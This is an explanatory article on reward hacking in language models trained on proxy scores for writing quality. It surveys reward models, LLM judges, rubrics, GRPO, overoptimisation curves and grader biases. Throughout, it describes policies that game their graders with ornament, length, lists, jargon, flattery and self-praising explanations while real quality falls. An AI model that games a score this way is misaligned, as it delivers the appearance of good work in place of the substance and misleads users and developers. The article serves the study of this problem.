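# Reward hacking in language models trained to write well: the form of a genre in place of its quality

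## What does it mean to train a model on a score for quality?

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system trained to raise a score does so without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. It can happen whenever nobody can measure the real goal directly, as with good writing. Developers therefore train language models on a substitute, which may be a prediction of which answer people would prefer, another language model's assessment, or a checklist. A model can score well on any of these by producing the outward marks of good writing, such as ornament and a solemn last line, without writing any better.

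In an invented example, the prompt asks for a short story about a woman who returns a library book forty years late. In one answer, the librarian cannot find the loan in the system, the woman insists on paying, and before handing the book over she takes out a note her brother once left in it. The prose is plain, and each event follows from the one before. The other answer opens by calling the book "a cathedral of unspoken afternoons", spends a paragraph on dust and golden light, and closes with the thought that silence keeps its own accounts. Nothing happens in it, and the images do not fit together. A careful reader prefers the plain story. The grader, meaning whatever produces the score in training, gives the plain story 1.0 and the ornate one 2.2.

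### From pretraining to a score

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to do what a reader asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its model GPT-3 to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, GPT-3 answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm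 adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In fine-tuning on examples, a model learns to imitate text that a person has written. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes its own attempts and learns to write more like the ones that score well. The 31,000 prompts of the last stage had no human labels, so if the reward model overrates a kind of story, no reader corrects the error before the policy learns from it.

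Even so, contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on such a score to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a learned score because a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run unit tests on the code, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Writing has no standard solution to compare with, so *StoryAlign* (2026) treats it as the harder case. The score for a story is a proxy reward, a number that training uses in place of the quality somebody wants.

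### Three kinds of grader

A reward model is a language model refitted to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, trained such models for fiction on 43,827 pairs of stories, each with a record of which one people had preferred. The usual training method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into scores. If answers A and B have the scores s(A) and s(B), the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

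P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

For the library stories the difference is 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2, and the formula gives 0.77, so the reward model predicts that about 77 readers in 100 would pick the ornate story. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. Because only differences enter the formula, the scores have no absolute meaning, as Liu and colleagues note. Scores of 102.2 and 101.0 would express the same prediction. A score of 2.2 therefore means only that the story should beat one with a score of 1.0, not that it is good.

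A large language model (LLM) judge needs no preference data of its own. A developer prompts an existing model to score an answer or choose between two, and the judge can write a critique before it gives a verdict. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of these methods, says critiques are easier to interpret than bare numbers but need extra processing before some training algorithms can use them. Critiques are attractive for fiction because a single score, as *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) objects, fails to explain why one story is better than another.

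A rubric is a written list of criteria. An LLM judge checks them one by one, and the weighted sum of its verdicts is the reward. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a rubric lists the dimensions to judge, what each one covers and how to score it, and a small model writes a new rubric for every request. Suppose a rubric for the library story gives 3 points for vivid sensory detail, 2 for a resonant ending and 4 for events that follow from one another. If the judge mistakes the line about silence for resonance and finds the plain story's ending too quiet, the ornate story gets 5 points and the plain one gets 4. A story earns nothing for qualities that nobody thought to include in the rubric, a limit that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) stresses.

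None of these measures quality precisely. On 2,480 held-out pairs of stories, Fein and colleagues found that their trained reward models agreed with the human choice 78% of the time, and the best ready-made judge they tried, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed 73% of the time. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a different benchmark, with eight kinds of writing, on which random guessing would score about 50. Claude 4 Opus as a judge averaged 61.0 there, one reward model 57.4, and the paper's own rubric-based grader 63.2. Some of the shortfall arises because people disagree with each other. The contractors who labelled data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, even though they were mostly not judging literary taste.

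### How the score changes the policy

A common algorithm for the last stage is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath* for mathematical problems. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, the grader scores each, and the algorithm compares every score with the mean of the group. An answer's advantage is its distance above or below that mean. Suppose the policy has produced four versions of the library story, with a mean score of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.77:

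| Story | Score | Advantage | Advantage divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornate, nothing happens | 2.2 | +0.9 | +1.17 |
| Ornate, with a thin plot | 1.8 | +0.5 | +0.65 |
| Plain and coherent | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.39 |
| Breaks off halfway | 0.2 | −1.1 | −1.43 |

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The plain story, the best of the four, becomes less probable along with the broken one because it scored below the group's average. Shao and colleagues also assign the same advantage to every token of an answer, so the algorithm treats the cathedral, the golden dust and the commas alike and does not single out whatever earned the score.

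Details of the arithmetic can bias the result further. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens of each answer, which dilutes the penalty on long bad answers. *OR Else* (2026) mentions a later variant, Dr. GRPO, that corrects a bias towards length. Shao and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation, but Baldo and colleagues do not. With this division, the right-hand column of the table would be the same if the four scores were ten times closer together, so a small difference in the grader's scores would push the policy as hard as a large one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this bias and notes that removing it weakens the signal from prompts where only a few answers succeed. If all four stories score the same, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, only the KL penalty still acts.

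That penalty is a charge for moving away from the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler, after a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) In the version of Ouyang and colleagues, the quantity that training raises is, leaving aside an optional term for pretraining text:

score − β × log(probability of the answer under the policy / its probability under the starting model)

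The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become eight times as probable receives a penalty of 0.21. The ornate story would have to become roughly 160,000 times as probable for the penalty to cancel its lead of 1.2 over the plain one. Over a story of 500 tokens, that takes an increase of only about 2.4% per token. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to curb over-optimisation, which is training past the point where real quality peaks while the score still rises. GRPO puts the penalty in the training objective instead of the reward. In both versions, it limits how far the policy moves regardless of direction, so a change that improves the stories is penalised as much as an equally large change that fills them with cathedrals.

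### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It concerns a proxy reward and a true reward, relative to a set of policies. The two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the reward that a policy earns on average. Some change of policy, in short, raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. If π writes mostly plain stories and π′ mostly ornate ones, the grader of the library stories meets the definition.

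"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that should clean three rooms of equal worth. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy than another while being worth less. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, which are worth more. Roughly, a proxy is safe if everything it omits is worth no more in total than any single thing it includes. A score for writing that counts ornament and omits coherence fails this test badly, because coherence is worth much more than ornament.

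The paper that introduced this definition calls it arguably too strict. It proves that when policies can assign any probabilities to their actions, as language models can, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. No learned grader of prose will meet this standard. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore proposes a different test. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the starting policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict definition.

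The disagreement matters in ordinary cases. Suppose the quality of a policy's stories starts at 50, climbs to 60 and slips to 55 by the end of training, while the score rises throughout. The fall from 60 to 55 counts as hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but not under Laidlaw and colleagues', because 55 is still better than 50. Experiments on text tend to use something closer to the first definition. Baldo and colleagues, for example, take a falling benchmark score alongside a rising reward-model score as their sign of hacking. They also use the term more loosely, for a policy that raises its score without improving at all. This looser sense suits writing, where complaints about stagnation are as common as complaints about decline.

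Skalse and colleagues state that a hackable grader is far from guaranteed to lead to a hacked policy. Whether training produces the harmful change is an empirical question.

### Schema fit

The ornate library story has the shape that readers expect of literary fiction, from the figurative opening to the hushed close. We can call this "schema fit", a descriptive label rather than an established technical term. It means that a text meets the outward form of a genre or type of answer, whether or not its content is good. Schema fit is a property of a text, whereas reward hacking happens to a policy in training.

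Fitting a schema is not a fault in itself. A detective story that plants its clues fairly also fits its schema, and a model that can write one has mastered a convention. The difference is in what the convention does for the story. A planted clue changes what the reader infers forty pages later, whereas the line about silence keeping its own accounts would fit many other stories and could be cut from this one without loss.

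A policy may also write good stories that are all alike. Each would satisfy a reader who saw only that one, and a grader that scores one story at a time cannot detect the lack of variety. Baldo and colleagues give the small example of replies that open with "Okay", which is harmless in one reply but a problem when most replies start that way.

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, can also raise scores. A model that tells an aspiring novelist her weak draft is brilliant gives a false judgement of her work, perhaps in good prose, whereas an ornate but empty story contains no claim about the user. Cheating on coding tests differs from both because it can be proved. A program that returns the expected outputs from a stored list will fail on a new input, but no comparable test can settle whether a story is empty.

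Form and substance cannot always be separated cleanly. Metre is part of what makes a sonnet good, so a grader is right to give credit for it. A reader who cares about craft might reasonably rank a sonnet with faultless iambic pentameter, correct rhymes and a turn at the ninth line, but no meaning, above a clumsy poem with a real thought in it. Training goes wrong when it repeatedly raises the score by replacing meaningful lines in slightly uneven metre with metrically perfect lines that mean nothing.

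## Why can a rising score go with worse writing?

In the stories used to train a reward model, ornament and substance tend to occur together. Writers who can find a good image can often also build a plot, so the stories readers chose contain more imagery than the ones they passed over. A reward model fitted to those choices rewards imagery because, within that data, imagery does predict which story readers chose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a similar account of length. If people rate long answers highly because they are informative, the reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

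A policy could raise its score by improving either ornament or substance, but ornament is easier to improve. One change in word choice puts images into every story, while each plot has to fit its own premise. The most direct evidence that models rely on simple features concerns length. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human preferences between summaries. They measured how much of the change in an answer's probability its length alone could explain. Length explained more of the change in the smallest model than in the larger two, and they hypothesize that a model with little capacity falls back on simple features.

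Training then moves the policy towards stories unlike those in the grader's data, with many images and few events. Ornament was correlated with substance in stories that people wrote for their own reasons, but nothing preserves that correlation once a policy adds ornament to raise its score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the score into a true part and a spurious part. If the way the two parts vary together after training differs from that in the preference data, raising the score can shift the policy towards answers that are higher in the spurious part but no more acceptable.

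### A toy model

A model with a single dial shows how the score and the quality separate. Let f be the amount of ornament in the policy's stories. Substance rises by 0.1 for each unit of f, since a concrete image usually brings a little content with it. The grader and a careful reader then arrive at

score = substance + 0.5f = 0.6f

true quality = substance + 0.5f − 0.1f² = 0.6f − 0.1f²

The squared term is the reader's growing impatience, which hardly matters while ornament is scarce.

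| Ornament f | Substance | Score | True quality | Score minus quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 6.0 | −4.0 | 10.0 |

If the grader's data held only stories with f between 0 and 1, its error there would never exceed 0.1, and nobody would have had reason to distrust it. Each further unit of ornament adds 0.6 to the score, without limit. Quality changes at the rate 0.6 − 0.2f, which reaches zero at f = 3, so every step beyond 3 makes the stories worse. By f = 6, quality is back where it started. The stories at f = 10 are much worse than those at the start, even though substance has risen throughout.

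The model assumes that the policy changes only ornament, that nothing limits how much it adds, that the grader stays fixed during training, and that the grader's straight line continues past the data. A KL penalty would stop f somewhere, but not necessarily at 3. A policy that could raise substance on its own would improve both columns, and a grader that had learned the squared term would not cause this problem.

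The assumption that ornament adds substance is generous, because ornament often takes up space that could have gone to events. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) analyses the case where the things people value compete for resources and the proxy leaves some of them out. It proves that if optimisation settles anywhere, it settles where the omitted things are at their minimum. If each unit of ornament in the toy model removes 0.1 of substance instead of adding it, the peak moves from f = 3 to f = 2 and falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

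### The measured curves

Checking for such a hump with human readers is expensive because every point on the curve needs many fresh judgements. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore replaced the readers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues. Its score served as the gold score, the separate measure that stands for true quality. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, marking the answer it scored higher in each pair as the preferred one. The team kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

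The policy pursued it in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, it writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, without any change to the policy itself. The other way was reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues measured how far either method had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the best of 1,000 answers lies at a d of about 2.4. With the starting policy's gold score set at zero, the curves that fitted were

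best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The constant a governs the early gain and b the later loss.

Setting the derivative of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n the derivative is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the derivative is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and its height is b times that distance. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice its peak distance, and the reinforcement-learning curve at about 2.7 times its own. If a best-of-n curve peaked at d = 2, the ideal n would be about 147, and losing the whole gain would take some 24 million samples per answer, so best-of-n degrades a text slowly. The toy model has the same form as the best-of-n curve, with f in place of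 d, only because we chose a squared penalty.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000. They trust the reinforcement-learning formula less near the start, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxy reward models and more data to train them both raised the peak true score. A policy of 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, so the more capable model did not over-optimise sooner.

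The curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much less regular. When the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, the top answer was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a far higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which also had a higher gold score than "A sponge".

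The gold scorer is itself a reward model, which limits what the experiment can show about writing. The falling curve shows scores from a larger model of the same family, so it cannot reveal any weakness that the larger model shares with the proxies. If both score solemn endings too highly, that error will not produce a gap between their scores. Gao and colleagues regard the difference between their labels and what people actually want as the main thing their setting leaves out.

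### Where the curve reappears, and where it changes shape

Some training methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), don't use a separate reward model. DPO trains directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. It can still over-optimise, even without a separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-4's preference between the model's summary and the one in the dataset as the gold measure. They found the same hump. Runs with a loose limit on KL often did best after a quarter of the training data and then declined, though one of the related methods, IPO, showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a plain quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the logarithm may have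 no special significance.

Rubric scores can also keep rising after quality starts to fall. In a medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In story-writing runs, *RLMR* (2025) reports longer answers that follow instructions less well, and *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports stories that came with explanations of their own merits.

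Quality can fall without rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a model as it trained on legal questions. As the proxy score rose, the answers grew longer and used more citations and legal jargon. An index of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum. Accuracy fell by 0.43 on 320 held-out questions, with 141 answers changing from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. On a smaller held-out set of 84, accuracy fell from 0.50 at step 15 to 0.33 at step 45, when the logged KL was still below 0.01. A rule to stop training before the policy had moved far would not have caught this in time. The loss was easy to see because legal questions have correct answers to check against.

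Other shapes are possible. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists steady improvement, a rise and fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery, and stresses that an imperfect proxy does not by itself determine which one occurs. For example, an error that adds the same amount to every score does no harm.

### Which errors do the damage?

Random error, on its own, wastes effort without making the writing worse. Suppose the score equals quality plus noise that has nothing to do with quality, both following bell curves. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in quality is then the gain in score multiplied by

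variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If quality and the error in the score have equal variances, half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality. With other variances the fraction can be small, but it is never negative, so quality rises whenever the score does. A different kind of error is needed to explain why quality would rise and then fall as the score keeps rising.

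One possible explanation is that the score occasionally overstates quality by an enormous amount. This error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed error there are policies with an average score as high as one likes, a KL divergence from the starting policy as small as one likes, and quality no better than at the start.

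A policy can raise its average score with little KL penalty by leaving almost every answer alone. Suppose the chance that an ordinary answer scores above x is 1/x³. A policy that pushes 1% of its answers above 1,000 gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Pushing one answer in 100,000 above a million also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of only about 0.0003. The other answers are as good or bad as before. If the chance fell as e^(−x) instead, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases, and the penalty could discourage such changes.

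Kwa and colleagues point out that such policies can exist without training finding them. They also looked for heavy tails and found none. The scores that one open reward model gave to 16,000 sampled answers roughly followed a bell curve. A search for text with extremely high scores turned up so little that using it in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of more than 13. These tests covered only two older reward models, and the search may have missed a high-scoring string. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) adds that best-of-n sampling avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, because the score can grow only as a power of log n.

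Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error has light tails and is independent of quality, quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens. That seems to contradict the measurements, in which quality rises and then falls. They favor the explanation that error and quality are not independent, because features that earn undeserved points also tend to make an answer worse. They don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones. For writing, dependence seems the likelier cause. In the toy model, the error is 0.1f², which involves no randomness or extreme values and grows as the policy adds more of f.

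### Would a more accurate grader solve the problem?

A grader that was right about every possible text would leave no error to exploit, and better graders do help, as the higher peaks for larger proxies show. But developers usually judge a grader by how often it picks the better of two ordinary answers. In the toy model, the more ornate of two stories is truly better whenever their values of f add up to less than 6. The toy grader therefore chooses correctly every time on a benchmark of stories with f below 3, even though training against it ends in stories that nobody wants.

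Optimisation samples texts very unevenly. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales. Suppose the starting policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. After training, 63% of answers come from the tenth that the grader scored highest and fewer than 1% come from the lower half, whereas a figure for the grader's accuracy gives the upper and lower halves equal weight.

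*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to compare graders that make errors in different places. With a grader that reverses the order of the best answers, the win rate looks acceptable while the policy stays close to its starting point, then collapses as the policy moves further away. A grader that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly does almost as well as a perfect one at moderate KL. The calculation assumes that errors only reshuffle the ranking, but it shows that accuracy matters most among the best answers. Accuracy is also hardest to get there, because the starting policy seldom writes such answers and people have seldom compared them.

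Results from trained policies partly support this. In a group of eight strong reward models, *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5, while the policies trained on them finished between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. With only eight models, all of them strong, this does not show that a poor reward model would do as well. With LLM judges, *R-Align* (2026) found that the share of correct verdicts only weakly predicted how the trained policy performed. A judge can pick the better story because it is longer, and training on that verdict rewards length. A measure that also took account of the judge's reasons predicted performance far better, with a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark.

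*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can improve a policy more slowly than a less accurate one. This happens when the more accurate model gives the policy's answers nearly the same score, so training gets only a weak signal about which answers to favor.

Collecting more comparisons raises the peak gold score, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the synthetic experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain in gold score grew in line with the square root of log M. This square root rises from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range, and another 500-fold increase in M would raise it only to 4.3. For the smallest proxy, log M without the root fitted almost as well, which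 would mean slightly better returns from more data. The experiment used best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning behaves the same way.

### What a grader cannot see in a single text

A grader that scores stories one at a time can't detect how similar a policy's stories are, even if it judges each one correctly. This pointwise scoring is the most common arrangement, according to the survey by Wu. A story that opens with rain on a window gets the same score whether one story in a hundred opens that way or all of them do. Having a model or a human labeller compare two answers side by side barely helps, because neither sees the other ninety-eight. GRPO samples a whole group of answers, but if the grader scores them one at a time, eight stories that all open with rain don't get lower scores for the repetition.

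Training can therefore turn a small preference into a habit. Suppose 5% of the starting policy's stories open with rain, and that opening earns 0.5 points more than any other, perhaps deservedly. With β at 0.1, the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of a rainy opening by e⁵, or about 148, so 89% of stories open with rain after training. An advantage of only 0.2 points would raise the share to 28%. Each of these stories may be slightly better than the one it replaced, but a reader who asks for ten will tire of the repeated opening.

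*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the usual training metrics also miss such a collapse, because they too assess one output at a time. Asking a judge to check for repetition doesn't solve this if the judge sees only one response. For example, a judge prompt in *Antislop* (2025), a paper on repetitive patterns in model prose, lists "Repetition issues" among its criteria but supplies a single response. The judge can mark down a story that uses the same image twice, but it cannot detect that the image also appeared in the previous forty stories.

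Overuse is easy to find by counting across outputs. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) asked six models for words as unlike one another as possible. On average, each model's ten most used words made up 25.5% of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most used in all three model families. Each of these words is a fine answer on its own. It is unclear from the count whether the narrowing came from reward training or was already present after pretraining.

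*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that a small model became more repetitive after training on rubric rewards for stories. Its repetition score, based on recurring word sequences, rose from 11.51 to 13.58. In a version that learned from pairwise comparisons and a staged curriculum, the score fell to 7.52. The experiment changed both at once, so it doesn't show which one reduced the repetition.

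## What do graders mistake for good writing?

Researchers can find out what graders overrate before using them to train a model. They can count which features appear more often in preferred texts than in rejected ones. They can also change one feature of a text, keep the rest as constant as possible, and measure how much the score changes.

### Length and lists in human choices

People who compare two answers choose the longer one somewhat more often than the shorter. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this in three collections of preference data that were popular at the time. In WebGPT, annotators compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferences came from votes on a technical question-and-answer site. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers, one of them under instructions meant to make it worse, so no person chose between them. The team trained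 a reward model on each collection, then measured how closely its scores followed length among eight answers to the same prompt.

| Data | Longer answer preferred | Reward model agrees with the label | Correlation of score with length | The same after balancing the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

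On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer would have matched the annotators' choice 55.7% of the time, and the trained reward model did only about six percentage points better. Yet the correlation between answer length and the reward model's scores was 0.72, so length accounts for roughly half the variation in those scores. The reward model therefore favoured long answers much more strongly than the annotators, who preferred them only slightly.

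Reward models favored longer answers partly because length was easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the model's scores for the two answers in each pair during training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero. The wide gaps were mainly in pairs where the longer answer had won, and when the model scored the losing answer much higher, that answer was nearly always the longer one. Discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often removed the correlation between length and score in two of the three datasets, but it also cut the WebGPT model's accuracy to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so the figures are more of historical interest than a guide to current graders.

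Readers of fiction also tend to prefer longer pieces. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their Reddit stories for length, readers preferred the longer story in 65.25% of pairs. A small reward model they trained on the unbalanced pairs strongly favored the longer story.

Graders favor lists more strongly than they favor length in the WebGPT data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

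In the Bradley-Terry formula, those two percentages correspond to score gaps of 0.64 and 0.18. If a reward model learned exactly these gaps, the reweighting formula with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of a list by about 600 and the odds of jargon by about 6. A two-in-three preference for lists is therefore large enough to put one in almost every answer.

### A public vote and its correction for style

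LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, and companies quote the ranking when they release a model. Since 2024 it has also published a ranking that corrects for style. Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, who described the method that year, added style to the formula as a separate influence on the vote:

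P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B) + γ × difference in style)))

The style term covers the length of the answers and their headings, lists and bold type, each with its own coefficient γ. The fit estimates these coefficients and the models' scores together from all the votes. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41, and the fit attributes 0.25 of that to A's longer answers. The remaining gap of 0.16 would give A only 54% of the votes if both wrote in the same style.

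The correction covers only the features someone chose to measure, so it would miss votes won by an overly friendly tone. It can also overcorrect, because a longer answer sometimes wins because of its content.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place ranking on LMArena. The version that had won those votes was an experimental one, tuned for conversation, that Meta had not released. Its answers were long and chatty, with many emoji. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized for human preference, and changed its rules. The released version later entered the ranking at around 32nd place.

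The two versions may have differed in more than style and tone, so the drop of about thirty places does not measure the effect of emoji alone, but LMArena's early analysis named style and tone as an important factor. The ranking came from people's votes, without a reward model. A reward model that predicted those votes perfectly would also have given the experimental version a high score.

### Where graders differ from people

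Separating a grader's own errors from tastes it shares with people requires both to judge the same pairs of answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues had both judge pairs that tested five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an ordinary answer to exaggerate one feature. For example, a plain answer about the benefits of exercise mentions healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis". Because rewriting also changes an answer in other ways, they then had the exaggerated answer rewritten without the feature and compared the two rewritten versions.

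For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Four reward models, all trained on the same open preference dataset, also judged the pairs, as did three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The reward models preferred the version with the list in 89.5% of pairs and the padded version in 60.1%. Annotators chose the lists about as often, and the reward models disagreed with the majority of annotators on only 12.6% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority on more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance. Disagreement averaged 39.4% over all five features. The amount of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with the human choice and +0.36 with the reward models' choice, so people on balance slightly disliked the features that the reward models favored.

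The LLM judges picked the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. People picked it about half the time, and the reward models picked it no more often than people did. Replacing a reward model with an LLM judge therefore changes which weaknesses the policy can exploit and may not reduce their number.

Some of the measured disagreement may come from cases where annotators had no preference. They could declare a tie, which counts as not preferring the exaggerated version, so a grader that scores a jargon-filled answer even slightly higher is marked wrong. This could inflate the totals, but it would not explain why the correlations with human choices and with reward-model choices have opposite signs.

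Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference label. After further training on these pairs and some ordinary ones, the models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general benchmark for reward models hardly changed.

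The repair increased disagreement over the other two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not been choosing either feature more often than people did, and the new training pushed them below the human rate. This is understandable because the added feature always appears in the answer that was already worse, so the new pairs include examples of lists losing but no examples of a good list winning. A developer who thinks people overrate lists might still want a grader that chooses them less often than people do.

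### Graders of fiction

The accuracy figures for fiction given earlier (78% for the reward models that Fein and colleagues trained and 73% for the best ready-made judge) measure agreement with votes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in reply to a prompt. A story needed at least ten votes to qualify. The winner of each pair needed a clear lead and had to have been posted later than the loser, so that it could not have won through longer exposure. Most of the other large judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek agreed with the votes about 70% of the time, and two small open models did so just under 60% of the time.

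Those votes depended on more than ornament. A model that used only a few dozen automatically extracted features predicted 61.2% of the choices. Characters' inner thoughts, stories that comment on themselves, and dark or ironic dialogue counted in a story's favor. Long explanations of an invented world counted against it, as did vivid sensory descriptions of pain or death, though only slightly. The team also read 50 pairs and noticed surprising twists and wordplay among the winners, while many losers seemed dry or confusing.

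Asking graders for reasons did not make them more accurate. A reward model that wrote a rationale before its verdict agreed with the votes only 72% of the time. The ready-made judges were right more often when their explanations discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations had little relation to accuracy.

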